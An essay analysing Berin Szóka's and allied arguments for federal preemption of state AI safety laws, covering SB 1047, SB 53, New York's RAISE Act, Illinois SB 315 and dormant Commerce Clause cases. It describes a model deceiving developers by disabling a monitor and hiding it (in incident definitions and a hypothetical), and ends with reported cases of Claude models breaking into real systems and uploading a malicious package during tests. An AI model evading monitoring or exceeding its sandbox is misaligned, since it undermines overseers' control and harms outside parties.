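# Berin Szóka on federal preemption and interstate commerce limits to state AI laws

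## What Szóka has said, and the legal terms needed to follow it

Berin Szóka is the president of TechFreedom, a nonprofit think tank in Washington that works on technology law and policy. He thinks that Congress should override intrusive state artificial intelligence (AI) laws, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and radio networks, has no power to do so in Congress's place. His view is part of a wider American dispute over who should govern AI. Congress has passed no general AI statute. Szóka's colleague Andy Jung noted in *Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025) that states were weighing hundreds of AI bills by April 2025, and that California and Colorado had already passed some.

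Critics of state AI laws usually make two arguments. One is that the laws form a "patchwork" in which many differing state laws apply to the same product. The other is that the Constitution already forbids states to burden commerce across their borders. Both arguments often accompany Szóka's position, but he has written little on the subject, and most of the detailed reasoning comes from colleagues and allies.

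TechFreedom describes its work as writing "simple rules for a complex world", meaning rules that focus on clear harms, can change over time and leave people free to tinker. The group distrusts top-down solutions and expects progress to come through messy trial and error. This outlook explains much of what follows, since a law that requires developers to prevent a disaster nobody has yet seen is close to the opposite of a rule aimed at a clear harm.

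Szóka's clearest statement of his position under his own name dates from October 27, 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back, and Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) replied for TechFreedom. (James Dunstan is the group's senior counsel.) Most of their filing concerns the powers of two federal agencies. Two sentences address whether anyone should preempt state AI laws, meaning displace them with valid federal law, and not just who may do so. In the first, they agree that preemption of "intrusive and potentially destructive" state AI laws is necessary, but say it must come from Congress and not from the FCC. In the second, they write that only Congress can preempt burdensome state AI laws and that it should do so "as quickly as possible".

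They give their reasons for thinking preemption necessary in a footnote, which cites two sources. One is an explainer by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer on the moratorium that Congress was then debating, which would have barred enforcement of state AI laws for a set number of years. The other is an essay by Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who argued that fragmented state regulation would impose large costs and still fail to protect consumers. Szóka therefore relies on others for the premise his argument most depends on, that preemption is necessary, and does not argue for it himself.

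The filing also does not identify any state law that should be overridden. The only state AI measure it names is a testing programme in Utah, which it mentions with approval. "Intrusive" and "burdensome" are judgments, as is "counterproductive", the word Dunstan used when TechFreedom announced the filing. A preemption statute would have to turn such judgments into legal categories. A narrow version might reach only a few laws on model development, while a broad one could override every state law that mentions AI.

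Szóka is clearer about what he would keep. He and his co-authors say they are not asking for complete deregulation. They want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to keep applying consumer protection law to AI and to publish a policy statement with concrete examples of what that law forbids. They also want a federal regulatory sandbox, a program that lets qualifying companies test products without following some of the usual rules while regulators collect data on the results.

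They acknowledge that the FTC's record is weak. In 2024 the agency charged Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, on the theory that a feature for drafting customer reviews had almost no use except to fake them. Rytr settled, two commissioners dissented, and no court tested the theory. Dunstan and colleagues point out that one settled case gives other developers very little guidance on what the law prohibits. The FTC strengthened their point by setting the Rytr order aside in December 2025, as Jung recounted in *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy* (2026).

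None of this amounts to a federal safety rule for the most capable models. Consumer protection law deals with deception and with injury to customers, and a sandbox relaxes rules. If Congress adopted only the October filing's proposals, it would remove state duties aimed at catastrophic risk and put nothing specific in their place. That may well be the intended outcome, but the filing does not discuss it.

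### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over state law. It comes in three forms, which differ in how much federal law must exist to override a state law.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". LawAI, a research group on law and AI, cites it as an example of Congress preempting the states while also cutting federal regulation. The AI moratorium would have worked the same way. As first proposed, it would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models or automated decision systems. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classes it as express preemption.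 LawAI still calls the moratorium unprecedented in substance and scope.

Under field preemption, Congress does not explicitly displace state law, but federal law occupies an area so fully that courts infer there is no room left for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example. For AI, Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, gives the example of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices. He thinks the bill would let those agencies occupy the whole field and so displace state AI laws by implication. That seems optimistic, because voluntary practices bind nobody and would give a court little basis for finding that federal regulation had filled the field.

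Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a federal statute required chatbot companies to keep their logs for a year and a state law required them to delete the logs after a month, the federal statute would preempt the state law.

Szóka has not said which form of preemption he wants, but his other positions leave little doubt that he would need an express preemption clause if he wants to remove state laws and put little federal law in their place. Field and conflict preemption both need a substantial body of federal AI law, and the October filing shows no support for creating one. It says that AI needs no new body of law for ordinary consumer protection problems, and that leaving privacy and data security to the FTC may be better than new legislation.

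### The California bill of 2024

A year earlier, TechFreedom had raised specific objections to a California AI bill, SB 1047. The bill covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. State laws define these by the amount of computation used in training, by training cost or by the developer's revenue, and SB 1047 combined the first two. Companies building models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to run safety tests, as Brice reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). They would also have had to keep the ability to switch off models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

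The harms in question were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* describes the bill's other provisions. Reason published the article in August 2024, and TechFreedom lists it among its own work without naming a writer. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have been responsible for "derivatives", including copies of a model that other people had modified. The article argues that developers who publish a model for anyone to alter cannot foresee every alteration, and so would stop publishing.

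Brice observed that SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of federal law. This feature of the bill matters most to the preemption debate, but TechFreedom's coalition did not address it.

In August 2024 eight organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, in a letter that NetChoice (2024) published. TechFreedom signed it, as did NetChoice, the R Street Institute, Chamber of Progress and four others. Szóka did not sign it personally. The signers objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. It asked developers to take reasonable care that their models would do no harm, although developers cannot control what users do with them. The signers preferred to punish the people who misuse AI. Their argument is strong for a general tool that anyone can repurpose, but weaker for the particular harms in SB 1047, because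 punishing the culprit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late to protect the victims.

The signers also called the harms "entirely theoretical". They wrote that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) to cause a mass-casualty event, and they quoted research concluding that large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". The first claim was true, but it is weak evidence against a law meant to act before such an event. The second no longer holds for later models.

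Their most technical objection was to the cost threshold, which the bill tied to the "average market prices of cloud compute". The signers said no such average exists in practice because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts, so a developer might not know whether the law covered its model. The bill also let a state agency revise the definition of a covered model but gave little guidance on how. These are fair criticisms of the drafting, though a legislature could avoid the pricing problem by setting the threshold in units of computation alone. The rest of the letter praises California's technology industry and warns against following Europe.

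The letter makes no Commerce Clause or preemption argument, and it does not complain that California was legislating for the rest of the country. Almost every objection in it would apply equally to an identical bill in Congress. The signers also pointed, with apparent approval, to other bills in the California legislature that would hold bad actors responsible, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought states should stay out of AI. The letter therefore shows that TechFreedom opposed one kind of rule, but not that it opposed states making rules.

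Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for reasons that only partly match the coalition's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. On the supposedly theoretical harms, he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

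In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act, so long as it rests on empirical evidence and science. He rejected the idea that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Opponents of state AI laws can therefore cite the veto against SB 1047's design, but not as support for leaving AI regulation to Washington.

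### The Commerce Clause, and a claim from 2009

The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1998, for example, Congress used that power to require websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting the children's personal information.

Courts have long read the same words as also limiting state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a legal memo published by the industry group American Innovators Network, describes it as a "negative command" that blocks certain state economic regulations. A state that taxed wine from neighbouring states but exempted its own would directly conflict with it. Laws that burden interstate commerce without discriminating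 against it are harder to judge. Rasheed, writing in a law journal, argues that Texas and Florida probably violated the clause when they restricted how social media companies moderate posts, but the courts that blocked those laws did so on other grounds.

Unlike preemption, which requires a valid federal law to displace state law, a dormant Commerce Clause challenge needs only a court and someone with standing to sue. If such a challenge worked against state AI laws, much of what Szóka asks of Congress could happen without Congress acting.

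Szóka appears never to have worked out that argument for AI, and the October 2025 filing does not make it. His colleagues did most of TechFreedom's other work on AI. Jung was the only person to speak for the group in TechFreedom's *AI Action Plan Should Uphold Free Speech, Promote Open Source Models*, which announced its March 2025 comments to the government. Those comments favoured enforcing existing law over writing new rules. Jung also represented the group on the panel for Washington Legal Foundation's *Debunking the Myth of AI Unregulation* (2025). Corbin Barthold represented it at the July webinar, TechFreedom's *The State of AI Regulation* (2025), opposite the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dozens of groups, including NetChoice and R Street but not TechFreedom, signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*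 (2026), a letter asking Congress for a temporary override. TechFreedom's absence proves little about what Szóka thinks, but the letter cannot be attributed to him.

The nearest he has come is *COPPA 2.0* (Szoka and Thierer, 2009), a paper about children's privacy. He and Adam Thierer wrote it while at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, another Washington think tank, and criticized state bills that would have extended the parental-consent rule to teenagers. Most of the paper concerns free speech and the practical difficulty of verifying ages. But it also lists a Commerce Clause violation among the bills' faults, because "Internet activity clearly represents interstate commerce that states have no authority to regulate". The summary claims only that the bills would "likely conflict" with the clause.

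The stronger sentence goes too far. It would invalidate nearly every state AI law, since almost every AI service reaches customers over the internet. But a business is not exempt from state regulation merely because it operates across state lines. In the 2025 filing that Szóka co-signed, Dunstan and colleagues argue against the FCC but cite rulings that left states free to act against telephone companies over late fees, misleading advertising and deceptive billing.

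## Why differing state rules are said to burden AI developers

Congress can override a constitutional state law simply because it thinks the law costs too much. Most complaints about the patchwork of state AI laws are policy objections of this kind, and they would still apply if a court ruled that every one of those laws was valid.

The claim that differing state rules burden AI developers combines two complaints. One is that companies must learn and obey many different state laws, and the other is that a single large state, usually California, in effect sets the rule for everyone. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because if California really governed AI for the whole country, developers would face one rule instead of fifty. States can resolve the first complaint by copying one another's laws, but if they copy California's, California's influence grows.

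Szóka has not said which of these worries him, but the authors he relies on have made both complaints.

### What Frazier, Thierer and Stout argue

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, Szóka's co-author from 2009, worry mostly about the number of rules. In their R Street Institute explainer, they warn that companies might have to track 50 sets of AI regulations, which would be hardest on startups. Their example is two bills then pending, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The Illinois bill would have required developers to publish a risk report every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. Frazier and Thierer concede that two such laws may not seem onerous, but say the costs add up quickly for smaller labs.

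Frazier and Thierer (2025) predicted in *1,000 AI Bills* that if even a handful of states passed something like the RAISE Act, labs would soon be searching for different auditors in different states, each applying different metrics. They also argued that California's SB 1047 would have let one state dictate AI development across the nation, because so many leading models come from there.

Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so a startup needs much the same legal analysis as a large company but has far less revenue to pay for it. He also says that costs multiply across states instead of adding up, because a company serving the whole country must meet the strictest requirement in force anywhere. To suggest the scale, he cites a projection that non-uniform state privacy laws would cost an extra $98 billion to $112 billion a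 year, with $20 billion to $23 billion of that falling on small businesses.

The point about fixed costs is sound, but the claim that costs multiply seems wrong, or at least needs a condition that Stout does not state. Suppose three states each pass a rule that costs $1 million to obey. The total is about $1 million if obeying the strictest rule satisfies the other two, and $3 million if the rules have nothing in common. Costs multiply only if the rules interact. For instance, if each state required its own version of the product and its own tests of every version the company sells anywhere, the company would need nine rounds of testing. A company that builds one version to the strictest standard avoids this multiplication.

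Stout's other main argument is that waiting for better information is valuable when a technology is changing fast and a mistaken rule is hard to undo. He cites a 2004 law in which Congress restricted the Federal Aviation Administration's power to issue new safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft, and he credits that pause with helping the industry grow. But Congress was restraining a federal agency, not the states, so the precedent supports waiting more than preemption. It also concerned people who had chosen to fly, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted weapon would not have chosen the risk, and their deaths would be harder to undo than a bad regulation. Waiting also helps only if someone collects the information. Stout wants federal agencies to gather data in the meantime but does not propose requiring developers to supply it.

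### One model for the whole country

The complaint about California rests on the fact that a developer normally trains one large model and sells it everywhere. Suppose a state required developers to remove all virology papers from their training data. A developer could train a second model for that state, paying twice for a very expensive step, or stop selling there. It could also give everyone the model without virology, but then a biologist in Ohio would have a worse tool because of a law no Ohioan had voted on. Rules on use are easier to confine to one state. If a state required chatbots to tell its residents that they are not human, a company could add the notice for users in that state without changing the product for anyone else.

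The two sometimes overlap. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state bills by Stout's own institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that some rules on use force developers to change how they build a system. For example, a rule that every hiring tool must pass a statistical test might require retraining the underlying model.

So the premise is strong for rules on training, and for rules on use that in effect regulate training. It is much weaker for rules that only require a developer to publish or report something, and the main state laws on frontier models are now largely of that kind. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is the successor to SB 1047, which he vetoed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than the earlier bill and "very light-touch". The text, reproduced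 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. None of these duties specifies what data to train on or how safe the model must be. A developer can comply without changing the model, so a user in Texas can get the same product as before.

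However, SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and fines it for failing to. Its commitments to California therefore bind its engineers everywhere, so a cautious company might train its models more conservatively, or promise less, than it otherwise would. The company still decides how strict its commitments are.

### One incident under three laws

New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

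All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and all three reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four branches:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and death or injury results;
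- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer find logs suggesting that a model in internal use has been deceiving them by disabling a monitor and hiding the fact. They already have good grounds to believe this is a critical safety incident, but they need until March 8 to be sure.

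| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| The report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
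| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Illinois has the clearest trigger. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. New York's trigger is looser. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) refers to a determination "or" a reasonable belief. A company might argue that it could wait for its determination on March 8 and report by March 11, though a careful company would not rely on that. California's SB 53 does not define discovery, so the deadline there is March 16 if Monday's logs count as discovery, and March 23 if only the confirmed finding does.

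These ambiguities hardly matter in practice, because a report filed by Thursday morning meets the deadline on every reading of all three laws. One document could also serve for all three, since each state's reporting system covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. If the engineers later find they were wrong about something on Thursday, each law lets them file an amended report.

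A developer that meets the strictest deadline must still send the report to four offices. If it tells none of them, it could owe three fines totaling up to $3 million for first violations, because each state's attorney general can sue separately. This duplication is real, but it is not a heavy burden for a company with revenue above $500 million.

Illinois adds a more serious requirement. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Complying with the California and New York laws does not satisfy any of this requirement. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which the other two states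 do not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York and Illinois each charge developers a share of the regulator's costs. Both also require a disclosure statement naming the company's major owners, which developers must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

None of these differences is a true conflict, in which one state forbids what another requires. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from reporting early, and neither California nor New York prohibits an outside audit.

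### How much of a patchwork there is

The usual reply to Frazier, Thierer and Stout is that state frontier AI laws have converged, which is true of their core duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "substantially the same core requirements" in all three states. In the same month, Skadden described the Illinois law as adding to an emerging patchwork. That description is also fair, because the laws differ in their additional requirements.

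New York changed its bill considerably, adopting California's revenue threshold and cutting its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act also left out the third-party audit. Frazier and Thierer were therefore half right about audits. Only one of these three states adopted them, so no lab has to find a different auditor in each.

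The state laws may not stay similar. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and a California department must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, so even the threshold the states now share could come to differ. Illinois added the audit but copied the other provisions.

Similar state laws also don't resolve objections to California's influence. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two states have chosen to largely follow it. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. People in states that passed no such law had no say in these laws, though so far the main effect on those people is that they can read more about the models they use.

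Another reply concerns the well-known count of 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first months of 2025. Frazier and Thierer themselves say that not all will pass, and they praise bills to study AI or promote its use in government. The International Center for Law & Economics survey concludes that the laws states are enacting do not support fears that preemption would wipe out most state AI law. This conclusion is meant to reassure opponents of preemption, but it also suggests that few state laws affect how models are built.

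Stout answers that even a proposed bill creates uncertainty and diverts money into legal planning, but that is true of bills in any legislature, including Congress. A better answer is that a few badly drafted laws can do plenty of damage. Frazier and Thierer point to algorithmic discrimination bills that use open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions" and define "developer" in conflicting ways. Colorado passed one of these bills in 2024. Such laws can apply to small firms that only use AI in hiring or lending, and courts in different states could interpret the same words differently. The patchwork argument is probably stronger for these laws than for frontier safety laws.

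States also say they are acting because Congress has not. Before signing SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a New York senator objected that the proposed moratorium would block state rules even if there were no federal standard.

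Frazier and Thierer reply that existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply, and that Congress has preempted state rules before without replacing them. They cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The tax law is the better example, because the FCC already regulated telephone companies, while Congress has given no agency a comparable role over frontier AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that differences among state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The existing laws that Frazier and Thierer list also would not normally require a developer to disclose that its model had been evading a monitor.

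California, New York and Illinois each let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, though developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. Illinois would also accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard required independent audits. If Congress passed a reporting rule without audits, California and New York could accept it in place of their own reporting rules, but Illinois could not. Congress would have to preempt the Illinois audit requirement to remove it.

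## Whether the Constitution already bars state AI safety laws

Several lawyers argue that courts could already strike down state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. Szóka states that conclusion in a 2009 sentence on internet activity but doesn't give his reasoning, so it has to come from other people.

Frazier (2025) gave one version of this argument to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) gave another in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups and would gain if the laws were struck down. The most careful and least confident version is *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network. It ends by describing the doctrine's boundaries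 as "in significant flux".

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Developing frontier models is a national matter. Frazier places it "squarely and exclusively" under federal authority, because AI affects national security and economic stability.
2. A state's authority stops at its border, and Congress's silence does not extend it. Frazier and the a16z authors both say this.
3. A state cannot confine a rule on model development to its own territory. Frazier's reason is that labs train one model for everyone. Perault and Ramaswamy add that nobody can keep an openly released model out of a particular state.
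4. The costs to other states far outweigh the benefits to the state's own residents. This is Perault and Ramaswamy's claim, and they made it about a pending California bill and an early text of New York's RAISE Act.

Frazier supports his claim of exclusive federal authority mainly with the Federalist Papers and the failures of the Articles of Confederation, not with a ruling against a state safety law. The Constitution forbids states from doing some things outright, such as coining money, but not from regulating dangerous products. The point about Congress's silence is true but adds little support, because states already had the power to protect their residents without a grant from Congress. Courts have tests for the remaining claims, which concern territory and cost.

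### Three ways a state law can fail

A state law is most likely to be struck down if it discriminates against outsiders. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine property tax exemption that favored charities serving mostly Maine residents over those, like a children's summer camp, that served mostly people from other states. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few AI proposals openly discriminate this way.

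A law that treats everyone alike can still fail Pike balancing, the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, Arizona required growers to pack and label Arizona cantaloupes in a way that a state official approved, even if they were selling the fruit elsewhere. The Court found Arizona's interest "tenuous" and the burden on interstate trade substantial. A law fails the test only if that burden is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits, so a law that burdens interstate trade slightly more than it helps residents survives. Arnold & Porter note that courts rarely accepted such challenges even before 2023. The classic successes involve transport. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), for instance, the Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks when Arkansas required straight ones.

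The remaining test, extraterritoriality, is whether a state is controlling commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Its leading case is *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), in which New York tried to stop dealers from selling milk they had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. The Court held that New York had no power to set prices in Vermont.

*American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997) applied these ideas to the internet. A federal trial court blocked a New York law restricting sexual material online because website publishers could not tell which readers were in New York and would have had to change their sites for the whole country. Such reasoning made Szóka and Thierer's 2009 sentence plausible. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's AI blog, argues that the factual premise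 no longer holds, since companies can now locate their users and switch features on and off by state. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it does not settle the commerce question. But a Texas Law Review essay, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, also argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether companies can tell where users are.

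### The pork case

Any challenge to a state AI law must now overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. Two groups of out-of-state producers sued, arguing that the law was void because it controlled how people raised pigs in other states, and that it failed Pike balancing. They did not accuse California of favoring its own farmers.

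The Supreme Court ruled for California, 5 to 4, but all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. The Court reasoned that many ordinary state laws influence what people do elsewhere in a national market. It read its older extraterritoriality cases narrowly, as forbidding laws that tie prices inside a state to prices outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the ruling as narrowing the doctrine.

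In a footnote, however, the Court suggested that a law directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state might violate other constitutional limits on a state's authority outside its borders.

On Pike balancing the justices split along two questions:

| Justices | Can a court weigh this burden against these benefits? | Did the producers allege a heavy enough burden? |
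|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

The producers needed a majority to answer yes to both questions, and only four justices did. Justice Gorsuch objected that a court has no common scale for weighing the humane treatment of animals against the cost of pork. Justice Scalia had complained in 1988 that such balancing is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy", a remark quoted in the Cato Supreme Court Review's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

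Both industry accounts misstate part of this. Perault and Ramaswamy write that the dissenters would have invalidated the pork law, but the dissenters would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid Pike claim, as the Federalist Society summary explains. Arnold & Porter err in the other direction by treating Gorsuch's passage on the burden as the opinion of the Court. That passage had four votes, and the heading of the opinion, which Barnett and Blackman (2023) reproduce in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, excludes it from the opinion of the Court.

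The error matters because that passage is the most damaging to AI developers. Its reasoning was that higher production costs were not enough to show a substantial burden, since farmers could change all their operations, separate the pigs meant for California, or stop selling there. The dissenters took the costs more seriously, which the producers had alleged were more than $13 per pig, a 9.2% increase, and $290 million to $348 million in total. In all, five justices thought a large national compliance cost could count as a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against the benefits. Justice Barrett might also find the benefits of an AI safety law easier to weigh than a moral objection to pig stalls, because courts in the trucking cases had long compared safety with cost.

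### Whether a model differs from a pig

Frazier responds to *Ross* that "a pig is a pig", but a model trained to satisfy one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. He says California did not force pork producers to change their whole process or alter the product, but a state rule on training would force labs to do both because they cannot afford 50 training runs.

The contrast with pork is less sharp than Szóka suggests. In his dissent, the Chief Justice already worried that California would force compliance on farmers who did not want to sell there, which is much the same complaint. But a biologist in Ohio could well end up with a worse model, whereas the pork producers did not show that Ohio shoppers would end up with worse pork. Arnold & Porter's list of the best remaining grounds for a Pike claim includes burdens that fall disproportionately on out-of-state consumers,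 laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or separating its products, and costs that it cannot pass on to customers.

How many of these apply depends on the developer and the rule. A company that offers a model only through its own website can block users in one state, though imperfectly. Arnold & Porter think a Pike claim is relatively unlikely to succeed where such blocking works. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot do this. The Harvard Law Review essay's point about switching features by state is right for a notice or an age check, and probably for some fine-tuning (the later stage of training that adjusts a model's behavior). It does not help with a rule about the original training data, because a developer that can identify users in Illinois would still need a second model to serve them.

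Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that AI companies cannot pass on their costs, because the leading models have free versions and so "there is simply no price to raise". This argument is weak for large developers, which also sell subscriptions and business access. Arnold & Porter warn that a court might treat giving a product away as one method of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect.

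### A transparency law and a training law

Compare a transparency law like SB 53 with the imagined ban on training models on virology papers.

Neither law discriminates against outsiders on its face. California's law would be an especially odd form of protectionism, since xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in its suit against Colorado. If anything, SB 53's revenue threshold favors smaller companies, although Perault and Ramaswamy worry that large companies might use regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals in other states.

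Whether a state law is extraterritorial depends more on where the developer works than on what the law demands. Arnold & Porter say states are "on relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within the state. California could therefore apply even the virology rule to a lab in San Francisco without regulating conduct outside the state. Illinois would have more trouble if it regulated the training itself, because it would need to show significant effects in Illinois. The memo gives a similar North Dakota law as an example of one that might fail. If Illinois instead banned the sale in the state of models trained on virology papers, the law would be much like the pork rule, which survived a court challenge.

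Perault and Ramaswamy object that disclosure laws also reach across state lines, because a company in Seattle or Austin must publish facts about work it does there. But requiring a company to describe its practices demands less than the pork rule did, which made farmers in other states change theirs if they wanted their pork sold in California.

The two laws differ most under Pike balancing. SB 53 takes some of a large company's staff time but doesn't change its product, so even a modest benefit would justify the law. Perault and Ramaswamy's strongest complaint, about startups without a lawyer, concerned the RAISE Act before New York adopted California's revenue threshold. The Illinois audit costs more than publishing a document but doesn't change the model either, so it should be treated much like SB 53.

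The virology rule is much more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it could change the model for the whole country, and a developer of open models could not escape it by leaving the state. If California passed it, the closest precedent might be the cantaloupe case rather than the pork case, since California would be controlling how local producers make a product they sell everywhere. California would still have a better defense than Arizona did. Preventing a biological attack is a weightier interest than regulating how growers pack fruit, and to strike the rule down, a court would have to find the burden *clearly* excessive.

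Frazier draws a similar line. He wants uniform federal rules for AI development but would let states regulate how people use AI and "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts". He does not say whether those obligations include SB 53's disclosures.

### Local benefits after the 2026 incidents

When TechFreedom's coalition called the harms in California's 2024 bill "entirely theoretical", it was in effect saying that the bill had no benefits for courts to weigh against its burdens. Courts should weigh the benefits again in light of evidence published in 2026. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded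 a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

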